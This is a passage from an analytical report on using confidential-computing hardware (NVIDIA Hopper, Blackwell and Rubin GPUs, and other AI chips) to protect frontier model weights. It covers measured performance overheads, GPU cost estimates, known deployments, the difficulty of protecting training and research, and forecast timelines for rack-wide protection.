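- **Less movement of conversation data.** Servers often store parts of old conversations in CPU memory. On an RTX PRO 6000, Yin and Wang stored only the parts that had come up at least twice, and the wait for the first token fell from 1.6 seconds to 0.5.

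In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the thread for copies was not yet standard in serving programs. A developer who ran an ordinary release in confidential mode could therefore still have lost a third of its output.

### NVIDIA's claim of 98 percent

NVIDIA describes inference performance in confidential mode as "nearly identical (up to 98%)" to ordinary performance. It tested Qwen3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion weights, on a B300 server with patched versions of SGLang and its supporting library. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, confidential mode reduced performance by 2.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the number of simultaneous requests. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, the reduction was 1.0 to 3.6 percent.

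Only two of the 14 combinations reached 98 percent, and the average was about 96. The claim describes good cases accurately but would be too optimistic for planning. NVIDIA gives no results for the time to first token, where Wang and colleagues found the largest delays. It also ran the ordinary server without symmetric memory, an option that can speed up communication between GPUs, so a fully tuned ordinary server might have been further ahead.

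Still, Asad and Grunseid's results for tuned software are close to NVIDIA's. The table shows how much the conditions matter.

| Source | GPUs | Model size (weights) | Load | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200 | 8 to 70 billion | One request, or automatic batches | 0 to 9% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | 7 billion | Various batch sizes | 4 to 8% |
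| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | 7 to 8 billion | Three models taking turns | 31 to 41% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 and 30 billion | 10 and 5 requests per second | 15 to 18% |
| Yin and Wang, standard software | One B300 | 26 to 35 billion | Continuous generation | 13 to 28% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 8 billion | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34 to 39% |
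| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Eight B200s | 229 billion | 1 to 128 requests at once | 0 to 14% |
| NVIDIA, tuned software | B300 server | 397 billion | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1 to 8% |

Nearly all of these authors work for companies that sell confidential computing or use it in their products. Martínez Ibarra's team, from the University of Murcia and IBM Research, is an exception. *Confidential LLM Inference* is another, though Intel provided money and hardware for it. Sellers have a reason to publish favorable results, but Phala and Confidential.ai also published unfavorable ones, which makes their figures more credible.

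### Encrypted NVLink, training and larger clusters

Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted NVLink directly on four B200s. Simple copies between GPUs were 11 to 18 percent slower with encryption. For two common operations in which all the GPUs combine or exchange data, they report a loss of 10 percent, but their own speeds show losses of 16 percent (156 gigabytes per second, down from 185) and 13 percent (130, down from 149). A small message took four times as long to arrive.

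Software can reduce the data the GPUs exchange, but it can't remove this cost. In one test, the GPUs split the calculations of each attention layer, and the performance loss grew from 9 to 14.5 percent as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000. In another test, with a different model, each GPU did its own attention calculations, and the loss fell from 11 to 2 percent.

Early estimates of the slowdown in training were high. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that each training step took 8.7 times as long on average with four protected GPUs, and 42 times as long for one model. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for this set-up, so the researchers imitated the encryption with their own GPU programs.

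Their analysis shows why training is demanding. To combine their gradients, *n* GPUs pass pieces around a ring in 2(*n* − 1) rounds, and in each round every GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. With *k* such exchanges per training step, each GPU performs

4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

cryptographic operations. For four GPUs and 142 exchanges, that is 1,704. Sending fewer, larger pieces reduced the worst slowdown from 42 times to 3.

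The slowdown was far smaller on real hardware. Asad and Grunseid trained two models of about 41 and 43 billion weights on eight B200s, and each training step took 13 and 11 percent longer, respectively, in confidential mode. Blackwell probably encrypts NVLink traffic in dedicated circuits, which Lee's team could not imitate. With FP8, a more compact number format, the increase was 24 percent. That result may reflect poor tuning, because FP8 should normally be faster than the standard format but was slower here even without protection.

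Tests on eight GPUs provide little evidence of how much confidential computing would slow a frontier training run, in which most of the communication is between servers. Nobody has published a large-scale test of confidential computing with that kind of communication. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites earlier work in which transfers between protected H100 machines reached only 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. A slowdown of that size would make large-scale training impractical.

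Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, also lacks a public benchmark. It alternates between generating answers and updating the weights, and the servers that generate answers need a fresh copy of the weights after each update. If a 1-terabyte model is spread over eight GPUs, each needs 125 gigabytes, which would take about 11 seconds to copy at the B300's protected speed and 2 at its normal speed. An 11-second transfer would be tolerable every ten minutes, but if the weights were updated every thirty seconds, it would take up more than a third of each interval.

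Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from protected hardware, says it has measured the overhead of further training Kimi K2-Thinking, a large model, on several Hopper GPUs. Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink, so even low overhead there would not show that the overhead is low on Blackwell.

NVIDIA says on its *Confidential AI Solutions* page that the Vera Rubin NVL72 offers "near-unencrypted performance" in its rack-wide mode, but no published benchmark covers it. With 72 GPUs exchanging data, the encrypted links will affect performance more than they do with eight.

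### From percentages to GPUs

A developer that loses some output to confidential mode can add GPUs to make up for it. If *N* GPUs each lose a fraction *L* of their output, the number of extra GPUs needed is

*N* × *L* / (1 − *L*)

The result is slightly more than *N* × *L* because the extra GPUs also run in confidential mode. The table applies this calculation to 100,000 GPUs.

| Output lost | Extra GPUs | Where a loss of this size occurred |
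|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 2,000 | NVIDIA's headline claim |
| 3% | About 3,100 | Tuned eight-GPU server with long answers |
| 8% | About 8,700 | Slightly worse than NVIDIA's worst case |
| 15% | About 17,600 | Mistral-7B on an H100 in July 2026 |
| 39% | About 64,000 | Standard SGLang on one B200 |

*Confidential LLM Inference* puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000. At that price, the extra chips needed to make up for a 2 percent loss cost about $61 million, and those for an 8 percent loss about $261 million, not counting servers, buildings and electricity. When demand is high, chips may be unavailable at any price, and the developer would then have to serve fewer customers. A frontier developer could probably accept a loss of 2 or 3 percent to protect its weights, but at 15 percent it would be tempted to protect only its most valuable model.

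Training is different because adding GPUs also adds communication, so the developer might accept a longer run instead. If each step takes 13 percent longer, a 100-day run takes 113 days.

Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential mode does not increase energy use, but this holds only for tuned software. In their worst test, the GPU drew 21 percent less power because it was often idle, but it produced 39 percent less output. Each token therefore took about 29 percent more energy.

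### Debugging, monitoring and maintenance

Blackwell's confidential mode, like the H100's, restricts performance-tuning tools, and NVIDIA's profiler stops tracing the GPU. The usual GPU timers also become unreliable, and some returned negative durations. This can directly slow serving programs, which use the timers to choose the fastest version of each calculation. NVIDIA's patch switches to a different clock.

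Measuring the overhead takes care. Asad and Grunseid found that programs run earlier could leave a protected GPU running slowly while reporting full utilization. One early test showed a 16 percent loss, but only 2 percent after a restart. An operations team that saw such a slowdown in production would have few tools for finding the cause.

Servers with several GPUs need another program, Fabric Manager, which runs on the host and controls which GPUs can reach each other over NVLink. On the B300 it could assign groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, and each change took 10 to 20 seconds. Yin and Wang encountered faults when it kept outdated settings. They also point out that a customer can't attest Fabric Manager or the routes it sets in the switches, so the customer still has to trust the operator for that part of the machine.

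Performance patches also create work for the security team, which has to review each new version of the serving program and update the key broker's list before servers can load the weights. A developer that updates its software every week has to repeat this every week or give up some speed by staying on an older version.

Some faults will appear only in confidential mode, where engineers can see the least. To investigate them, the developer could keep a few servers in NVIDIA's DevTools mode, loaded with a less valuable model. That would help with problems in the serving software, but not with faults that depend on the real weights.

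## Who runs models this way today, on NVIDIA and other chips

Companies have begun to serve large models from protected hardware, even though the protection slows the models down. Most of the deployments they have announced keep users' data private, and only a few hide the weights from whoever hosts the model. In their announcements, companies often promise both protections in the same sentence.

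### Hiding prompts and hiding weights

Suppose a hospital sends patient records to a model that a developer runs in a rented cloud. The hospital doesn't want the developer or the cloud company to read the records, and the developer doesn't want the hospital or the cloud company to copy the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, treats protecting user data and protecting model weights as independent goals that need separate designs.

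Protecting user data and protecting model weights involve different attackers. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private language-model services, points out that a company that controls its own servers can read everything its users send. Protecting user data therefore includes keeping it from the developer, whereas protecting weights means protecting the developer, mainly from the host.

The two goals also differ in what the public can check. Users need to know that the software inside the TEE doesn't store their prompts, so an independent party has to inspect it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest publishing the source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone can compile the program and compare the result with the published version. A developer protecting its own weights doesn't have to convince anyone else, so it can keep the code and the key broker's policy private. Outsiders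 can learn a lot about a privacy service, but they mostly have to rely on what a company says about how it protects weights.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, argues that the protections for users' queries can also protect model weights. If the weights are readable only inside the protected area, a thief has to break the same defences that guard the queries. This argument holds only if the developer keeps no readable copy elsewhere and its staff can't obtain the key. A service can keep users' queries private without meeting either condition.

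Keeping prompts private can conflict with protecting the weights, because a developer that can't read prompts will find it harder to notice a customer who is using the model's answers to copy it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) mentions a possible remedy, in which the protected software would run the model only if a safety classifier had signed the request.

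### The known deployments

The best-documented deployment is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple built it on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the work would move to Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel CPUs that use TDX. Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the GPUs are Blackwells and that Google's Titan chip provides a root of trust for the server.

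Apple's design addresses several weaknesses of ordinary confidential computing. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system, which should make it harder to slip in a server from an attacker's workshop. For any component that could leak user data, the software attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers, so one stolen key should not be enough to forge it. The system holds its attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input, so a prompt that took over the program running the model would not give an attacker direct access to them.

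Apple also doesn't rely on the CVM to keep out a hostile host. It treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base (TCB), and it worked with Google to build an open-source version of the host software that researchers can inspect. Apple wanted more protection than NVIDIA's and Intel's features provide, even in a large cloud company's guarded data centers. A developer with valuable weights has at least as much reason to want that protection.

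The announcement's promises cover users' data, not weights. The weights probably benefit too, because the design gives nobody privileged access to a running machine. Apple described the launch as a summer preview during which it would phase in the full set of protections, while NVIDIA wrote that its GPUs "are now used" in the service. Both can be true, but the first users may not have received all the protections Apple had described.

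Google's plan to run Gemini on customers' premises is more relevant to protecting weights, because the customer hosts the model. IT-Online's *Nvidia brings agentic AI reasoning to Google Cloud* (2025) reported that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that runs in the customer's data centre. The customer's prompts and fine-tuning data would stay private, and the model's owner could prevent unauthorised access and tampering. A year later, NVIDIA said Gemini on Blackwell GPUs was in preview.

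This is a hard test of the technology because a customer who wanted to steal Gemini could spend unlimited time alone with the server, and the interposer attacks of 2025 require little more than that. Google can choose its customers and sue any that steal the model, but this deters a foreign intelligence service far less than a bank.

NVIDIA says that SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Dell use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights and companies' data on Dell's systems. It also says that Deepgram, which makes voice models, and the security company Fortanix keep weights and audio encrypted on customers' premises while the models run. NVIDIA gives no dates and doesn't say whether either product is live.

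Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, has a product called Model Vault Encrypted that hides prompts from both Cohere and the cloud operator. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the customer's software first checks the server's attestation through Intel Trust Authority. It then encrypts each request with a key that the protected environment created, so the machines that pass the request along handle only ciphertext.

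Cohere claims in the primer that memory dumps and similar attacks "yield nothing useful". That claim is too strong after the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, although Cohere lists physical attacks and side channels among the remaining risks. Jiemian News (界面新闻) reported in October 2026 that Cohere plans to add Confidential Bare Metal, NVIDIA's mode without a hypervisor, to Model Vault.

| Deployment | What the companies promise to protect | Status |
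|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Users' data | Preview from June 2026 |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Prompts, fine-tuning data and the model | Preview in April 2026 |
| SpaceXAI's models on Dell systems | Weights and companies' data | Not stated |
| Deepgram's voice models with Fortanix | Weights and audio | Not stated |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Prompts and answers | Documented for customers to deploy |
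| Cohere's Model Vault on Confidential Bare Metal | Models and data, according to NVIDIA | Planned in October 2026 |

界面新闻 names CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as cloud companies that support the technology, but their support doesn't show that anyone runs a frontier model there in confidential mode. Surveys don't show it either. VentureBeat cites a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, in which 18 percent of organisations had confidential computing in production and 57 percent were testing it, but these figures aren't limited to AI. In the same survey, 84 percent of respondents reported difficulty validating attestation.

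Even the companies' claims to be first need checking. In April 2026, NVIDIA called Google's preview of the RTX PRO 6000 the first confidential Blackwell offering in the cloud, but Corvex had announced its eight-GPU B200 service a month earlier.

### OpenAI, from proposals to its own chip

OpenAI was early to argue in public for this kind of protection. Its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed six security measures, the first of which was trusted computing for GPUs and other AI chips. OpenAI hoped that each GPU would prove its identity, that weights would stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, and that developers could encrypt their weights so that only particular GPUs could decrypt them.

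GPUs can now prove their identity. The other two capabilities OpenAI hoped for exist only in a weaker form, at least on the H100, because the weights are still readable in the CVM while they load.

OpenAI described confidential computing for GPUs as nascent, noted that the CPU versions had had vulnerabilities, and wrote that success was "far from given". Most of its other proposals assumed that the chips would sometimes fail. They included networks that can work without the internet, a rule that two people must be present for sensitive work, and remote switches to isolate a data centre or wipe its data.

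OpenAI's publications since then have been less specific. In its security plan for OpenAI for Countries, a programme for building AI infrastructure with other governments, OpenAI promised "hardware-backed security" and strong cryptography but did not mention confidential computing. "Hardware-backed security" could mean a full TEE or just a security chip that checks how the server starts.

OpenAI also has a long-term plan to encrypt ChatGPT messages on the user's device, which *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* interprets as a service based on TEEs. OpenAI announced the plan while fighting a court order to hand over 20 million user chats in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. The plan would protect users' data, but not necessarily the model weights.

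In April 2026, according to NVIDIA, OpenAI was running some of its most demanding work, including ChatGPT, on Grace Blackwell racks at Google Cloud. NVIDIA did not extend its confidential mode to those racks until October, so ChatGPT was almost certainly running on them without that protection. The same is almost certainly true of Thinking Machines Lab, which was using such racks at Google for training.

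OpenAI may eventually rely less on NVIDIA. It has designed a chip called Jalapeño with Broadcom for running models, and planned to deploy the first ones by the end of 2026. OpenAI has also advertised for a hardware security architect to align hardware with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". These sources don't establish that Jalapeño has a confidential mode. But a developer that designs its own chip can build in a root of trust that it has checked itself, which NVIDIA's customers can't do.

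### Anthropic's trusted loader

In June 2025, Anthropic described a more detailed design that it was working on. A small program, the loader, would be the only software that handles readable weights. The rest of the software that serves Claude would run outside the loader and send it encrypted requests. To that software, the loader would look like an ordinary AI chip.

1. The loader starts in its own virtual machine. A security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM) measures each stage of the start-up.
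2. A key server checks the measurements, then releases the key for the weights.
3. The loader decrypts the weights and sends them to the AI chip.
4. For each request, the loader decrypts the customer's text, runs the model and encrypts the answer before returning it.

The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, and several engineers must review a program before the server signs it. An intruder who took over the surrounding software could send the loader requests but could not make it run new code.

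This protects against different attackers than NVIDIA's confidential mode does. The hypervisor keeps the loader separate from other software, so Anthropic has to trust the hypervisor, and it says it relies on its cloud providers to secure both the hypervisor and the building. NVIDIA's design treats the hypervisor as hostile. But Anthropic's review rule limits what one dishonest engineer can do, which a GPU that accepts any program from its CVM does not.

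Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA's GPUs, and it accepted the weaker isolation because not all of its AI chips fully supported confidential computing. It said the work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict which features would result, so the post suggests where Anthropic was heading but doesn't show that it had a finished defence.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

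The clearest public commitment for Gemini concerns deployments on customers' premises. It covers serving the model and protecting customers' fine-tuning data, but does not cover how Google protects the weights in its own data centres. SpaceXAI's work with Dell also concerns copies of a model that leave the developer's possession.

Meta uses TEEs in WhatsApp's Private Processing feature to keep people's messages hidden from Meta while AI processes them. Meta has also published the weights of many of its models, so those weights don't need to be hidden from the host.

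Training is the biggest gap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't cover it in their 2025 white paper. OpenAI's 2024 proposals, the description of Anthropic's loader, and the announcements about Gemini and SpaceXAI's models don't report that any company has trained a frontier model inside a TEE.

### Chips other than NVIDIA's

A developer that uses several kinds of chip has to protect the weights on all of them, because a thief needs only one copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to bring an AI chip into a protected environment, with different risks.

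| Design | Where software or hardware decrypts the weights | What the host could still attack |
|---|---|---|
| The AI chip obtains the key itself | Only inside the AI chip | The chip's own firmware and package |
| A CPU TEE and a TEE in the AI chip share an encrypted link | In the CPU TEE, then again in the AI chip | Either TEE |
| A CPU TEE controls an AI chip that has no TEE of its own | In the CPU TEE | The unencrypted link and the AI chip's memory, unless other hardware protects them |

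The first design matches what OpenAI hoped for in 2024. The CPU would only pass encrypted data along, so attacks on its memory would no longer expose the weights. NVIDIA's H100 uses the second design, with Intel or AMD supplying the CPU TEE. Anthropic's loader resembles the third design.

In the third design, the server must stop other software from using the AI chip. One method lets only the TEE's CPU cores communicate with the chip. Another uses memory that the TEE can write to but only the chip can read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach is "not airtight", because the data travels to the chip unencrypted.

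**Amazon's Trainium.** Amazon isolates its customers' virtual machines with the Nitro System, its own combination of hardware and software. It designed Nitro so that its staff cannot access those machines, and it promises this in its service terms. An outside company has reviewed the design, which matters because customers can't easily verify this themselves.

A customer can also create a Nitro Enclave, an isolated environment whose signed attestation report contains measurements of the software inside. The enclave has CPU cores and memory but no AI chips, so a developer using Trainium has to rely on Nitro's isolation of the whole virtual machine, or work around the lack of AI chips as Anthropic's loader does.

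Amazon designs both Trainium and Nitro, signs the enclave's attestation and runs the data center, so it can fix a fault anywhere in the system without waiting for a supplier. But a developer worried about Amazon's staff, or about someone who has taken over their accounts, has no hardware attestation from a separate company to check. An NVIDIA GPU at Google does provide one, and a dishonest Google employee can't produce NVIDIA's signature.

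The choice of key service can undo the protection on any of these chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who steals a developer's administrator account at Amazon. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, finds the key in Amazon's key service, and edits the policy so that they can decrypt the files, all without attacking the TEE. Running the key service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer has to build and secure it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service for a risky model offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

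Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models on TPUs for users of its phones and other products. The user's device checks the servers through attestation before it sends anything, and Google says even Google can't read the data. Like Apple's service, Private AI Compute is meant to protect users.

Whether the operator is an outsider to the weights' owner depends on whose model it is. When Google runs Gemini on TPUs, it already owns the weights, so isolation can help mainly against intruders and dishonest employees. When Anthropic rents TPUs, Google is an outside host that also designs the chips and supplies the root of trust. Private AI Compute is a Google service for Google's own users, so it doesn't give a company that rents TPUs proof that Google can't read its weights.

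AMD's SEV-SNP covers the CPU's memory but not the memory of a separate GPU, such as an AMD Instinct, so buying both chips from AMD doesn't automatically protect the weights while a model runs. The GPU also needs its own isolation, attestation and encrypted link.

AMD's GPUs appeal to frontier developers for reasons other than confidential computing, such as memory. VentureBeat presents AMD's Helios rack, with 31 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as an alternative to NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, which has 20.7 terabytes. The additional memory, about 50% more, leaves room for a larger model or more simultaneous conversations. A developer that switched to Helios for the memory would still have to find out whether the rack could prevent its operator from reading the weights.

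**Microsoft's Maia.** Microsoft offers confidential virtual machines on Azure, including some with NVIDIA GPUs, and designs Maia for use in its own data centres. As with AMD, protection for the virtual machine doesn't extend to the AI chip unless Microsoft has connected the two. Microsoft would also have every role that Amazon has with Trainium. Until Microsoft documents such a connection and a way for customers to attest it, an outside developer should treat weights on a Maia chip as readable by the host.

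### Why serving is easier to enclose than training and research

Anthropic's design depends on the fact that a program serving a model does the same thing all day and sends out very little data. The small loader can stay the same for a long time, while engineers change the rest of the serving software as often as they like.

Researchers testing a new training method change the code that handles the weights, perhaps several times a day. If colleagues have to review each version before the key broker will accept it, the research can move only as fast as the reviews. If researchers can approve their own code, attestation proves only that the server is running what the researcher wrote. That program might save a readable copy of the weights, whether for debugging or for theft.

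Many researchers also need to see inside the model. Those who study how a model reaches its answers record the numbers that each layer passes to the next. With enough of a layer's exact inputs and outputs, someone could in principle solve for its weights, as they could by tapping NVLink. Withholding only the weight files from these researchers would therefore not fully protect the weights.

Limits on outgoing data illustrate the difference. Anthropic has suggested building such a limit into the loader. If the limit were 1 gigabyte a day and the weights took up 1 terabyte, a thief would need 1,000 days to send out a full copy. The limit would barely restrict a serving system, because 1 gigabyte holds 250 million tokens of answers at about four bytes per token.

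Suppose a researcher wants to record the numbers passed between layers in a model with 100 layers. If each layer passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, each token produces 2 megabytes of data, and the researcher reaches the daily limit after 500 tokens, or about a page of text. Raising the limit a thousandfold would make the research practical but would also let a thief take the whole model in a day.

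Developers have so far described more conventional protection for research. OpenAI said in 2024 that researchers can't train a model unless its weights are on the research systems, and that attackers target those systems and the staff's login details. A month later, it outlined its defences in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, they include identity checks, separated networks, a key management service and role-based permissions. These measures control who gets access, but they can't hide the weights from an approved researcher or from someone who controls the underlying machine.

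For models that need SL4 or SL5 security, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two options. The developer can train on ordinary but well-guarded servers, then encrypt the finished weights and destroy every readable copy. Current hardware allows this, but the weights are exposed throughout training, and one forgotten checkpoint or backup would leave a readable copy. The developer can instead train inside a TEE from the start, so that even its own staff never have direct access to the weights. That would require protecting the network between racks, which NVIDIA's rack-wide mode doesn't cover.

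A developer could also have researchers try out ideas on smaller models in an ordinary cluster, and run only reviewed programs on the largest model, inside the protected area. But some abilities and faults appear only in the largest models, and the people best able to investigate them would have to wait for permission.

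## When frontier developers could rely on it, and who sets the date

Developers need more features to protect their largest models, including during training. NVIDIA has announced some that customers can't use yet, and nobody has announced the others. NVIDIA's earlier chips give a rough idea of how long the announced features will take to reach customers.

### Three delays so far

NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022, and its confidential mode became generally available 23 months later. The delay would be 25 months if measured to NVIDIA's public announcement of the mode in April 2024.

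Blackwell followed in March 2024. Corvex reported its eight-GPU B200 deployment on 3 March 2026, just under 24 months later. The company claimed only to be "among the first", so someone else may have deployed one earlier.

NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell racks took longest to get confidential computing. NVIDIA introduced them in the same March 2024 announcement, and 界面新闻 reported on 21 October 2026, 31 months later, that NVIDIA had extended the feature to them. Supermicro had already advertised it for its version of the rack. That was probably premature, because NVIDIA did not mention the racks when it listed Blackwell products with confidential computing in July 2026.

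| Platform | Announced | End point | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one GPU | March 2022 | General availability, February 2024 | 23 months |
| B200, eight GPUs | March 2024 | Production deployment reported, March 2026 | About 24 months |
| Grace Blackwell rack | March 2024 | Support announced, October 2026 | 31 months |

Three cases are weak evidence, and these are weaker still because they all come from one company and two share a start date. The delays also have different end points: supported software for the H100, a customer's press release for the B200, and an announcement for the rack. Rack customers will therefore have waited longer than 31 months.

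Including the single B200 would also lower the bottom of the range from 23 months to at most 17, because it had a supported confidential mode by August 2025, 17 months after the announcement. NVIDIA marked only the RTX PRO 6000 as new in that month's release notes, which suggests that B200 support arrived even earlier.

### Applying the delays to Rubin

According to CRN Asia, NVIDIA first revealed the Vera Rubin rack in March 2025 and launched it in January 2026, so Rubin's date depends on which event one counts from.

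| Start of the count | After 23 months | After 31 months |
|---|---|---|
| First reveal, March 2025 | February 2027 | October 2027 |
| Launch, January 2026 | December 2027 | August 2028 |

Rubin's January 2026 launch matches the earlier cases better than its March 2025 reveal, which was a preview. At the launch, as with the H100, NVIDIA announced a product that customers could buy within months.

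Counting from the first sales gives a similar answer. The H100 reached the market in late 2022, 14 to 16 months before its confidential mode was generally available. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* puts the first production shipments of Vera Rubin in autumn 2026. With the same delay, its confidential mode would be generally available between November 2027 and March 2028.

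There are good reasons to expect a shorter wait for Rubin. NVIDIA had to build the H100's confidential-computing software from scratch, but Rubin is its third generation with a confidential mode. The Grace Blackwell rack's confidential mode was probably delayed because the Grace CPU could not create a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which the Vera CPU can. NVIDIA also makes Vera and Rubin itself, so it does not have to wait for Intel or AMD to finish their part.

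The eight-GPU Rubin server shows how much the delay might shrink. NVIDIA launched the server alongside the rack in January 2026 and announced confidential computing for it nine months later, in October, about when the first Rubin systems were due to ship. If the rack follows the same pattern, customers could have confidential computing on it in early 2027.

A serious flaw found late could also force NVIDIA to delay the mode or withdraw it. Vera is NVIDIA's first CPU with confidential computing, and new CPU protections have often needed fixes. Nobody outside NVIDIA has published a test of attestation across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

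The hardware that needs protection is also changing. The Decoder's *With Groq 3 LPX, Nvidia adds dedicated inference hardware to its platform* (2026) describes a later system, the Vera Rubin Ultra NVL576, that joins eight racks into one NVLink network of 576 GPUs. Developers that move to it will want protection for all eight racks, including the optical cables between them.

A range from early 2027 to August 2028 seems reasonable for the first usable rack-wide mode on Rubin. A developer that waits for outside researchers to test the mode could wait another year or two, since the TEE.fail results appeared 20 months after the H100's confidential computing mode became generally available.

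### What an update can fix

NVIDIA could fix some of the weaknesses found so far by sending new firmware or software to GPUs already in use, but others are permanent features of the chips.

| Weakness | What would fix it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Readable labels and revealing delays in commands to the GPU | Firmware and driver update | NVIDIA |
| No replacement of session keys in some multi-GPU modes | Driver update | NVIDIA |
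| Speed lost to small copies and launches | Changes to serving software | NVIDIA, AI developers and the software's maintainers |
| GPU's report not tied to the CPU's | Update, if both chips support TDISP; otherwise new silicon | NVIDIA with Intel or AMD |
| Unencrypted NVLink on Hopper | A newer GPU | NVIDIA |
| Same data producing the same ciphertext in CPU memory | A newer CPU | Intel and AMD |
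| Extractable key seed in AMD's Milan | A newer CPU | AMD |
| GPU isolation that depends on the CPU | Probably new silicon | NVIDIA |
| No tamper protection around the compute cores and memory | New packaging, or an enclosure added later | NVIDIA or server makers |

Updates can make a GPU more secure after a developer buys it, as the update rows show. For example, Blackwell's eight-GPU mode uses NVLink encryption, which the chips supported before the driver did.

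The silicon rows are harder because, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, security features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the designer sends a chip to the factory. A developer that asks for them once the chip is on sale has to wait for another generation. The team also notes that Blackwell relies on the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) for memory isolation and code verification, but wants the GPU to control both itself.

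Operators may be able to improve CPU protection without replacing the GPUs. In an eight-GPU server with Intel or AMD processors, the GPUs sit on their own baseboard, so they could probably be attached to a new motherboard with a better CPU. In a Grace or Vera rack, the CPU and GPUs share a tray and a direct link, so replacing one without the other looks much less practical.

Petrie and Aarne discuss retrofits as a way to prove how developers use their chips, but the same options apply to protecting model weights. A manufacturer could add a tamper-detecting enclosure to existing hardware, or replace the network card or management controller with a more secure version. Either retrofit is quicker than redesigning the GPU and needs less help from NVIDIA. However, an attacker may find it easier to separate an added part from the GPU, and someone has to guard the hardware until the retrofit is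 installed.

### Replacing the installed GPUs

For features that need new silicon, Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading chip designs would take one to four years. This range is rough because NVIDIA does not publish its design schedule. They mention reports that a major change takes about three years from design to rollout.

Older chips remain useful after the new ones go on sale. Petrie and Aarne allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the older chips, based on data from the research institute Epoch AI, which brings the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, replacement would finish between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

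New chips displace old ones faster when companies install far more computing power every year, so a slowdown in construction would extend the wait.

But a developer can protect its most valuable weights before it replaces every GPU. It can put those weights on the new chips as soon as it has enough, and use the old chips for less sensitive models. Full replacement matters more for training, which can occupy most of a developer's hardware, and for the international agreements that Petrie and Aarne have in mind.

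### NVIDIA and the CPU makers

NVIDIA controls more steps than anyone else. It designs the GPUs, issues their identity certificates and decides which configurations its driver supports. Only NVIDIA can fix a flaw in the GPU's firmware, because the chip accepts only code that NVIDIA has signed. NVLink is also NVIDIA's own technology, so NVIDIA alone decides how it should encrypt data.

Confidential computing helps NVIDIA sell GPUs to banks and hospitals, and it lets frontier developers run their models in more places. Those sales depend on protection that satisfies customers, which need not be strong enough to stop a state attacker. Tamper-resistant packaging would add cost to every GPU, and most buyers would get little from it.

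Thiergart and colleagues recommend that large customers write security features into their contracts and test a sample of chips before accepting delivery. The tests would check that the host can't read the GPU's memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

A single customer may have little leverage over NVIDIA. CRN Asia reported in January 2026 that the company expected $500 billion from Blackwell and Rubin over two years. A developer's threat to leave is more credible if it can move to Google's TPUs, AMD's GPUs or its own chip, as OpenAI may be able to do with Jalapeño. NVIDIA would also find it harder to refuse if several developers asked for the same feature.

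Governments can influence NVIDIA because it needs permission to export its most advanced chips to some countries. NVIDIA has expanded its compliance programmes to oversee more closely how customers buy, deploy and access its technology. A government could attach weight-security conditions to export permissions, though these would cover only chips sold abroad.

Intel and AMD decide how well the CPU protects a CVM, and both exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Better memory encryption would take up memory and slow the CPU, and many of their customers have no use for it, so they are unlikely to add it unless large buyers ask.

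NVIDIA's Vera CPU gives it some leverage over Intel and AMD. A rack with Vera needs no processor from either company, so both could lose AI business if customers decided Vera was safer. For now they still have a place in the market, because NVIDIA's eight-GPU Rubin server uses x86 CPUs.

Arm's influence is less direct because it designs an architecture, including extensions for confidential computing, that other companies license. NVIDIA designed Vera's Arm-compatible cores, so it makes many of the decisions that affect Vera's security. Arm can set common rules and tests for its licensees but can't install an update on their chips.

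### Cloud companies and standards bodies

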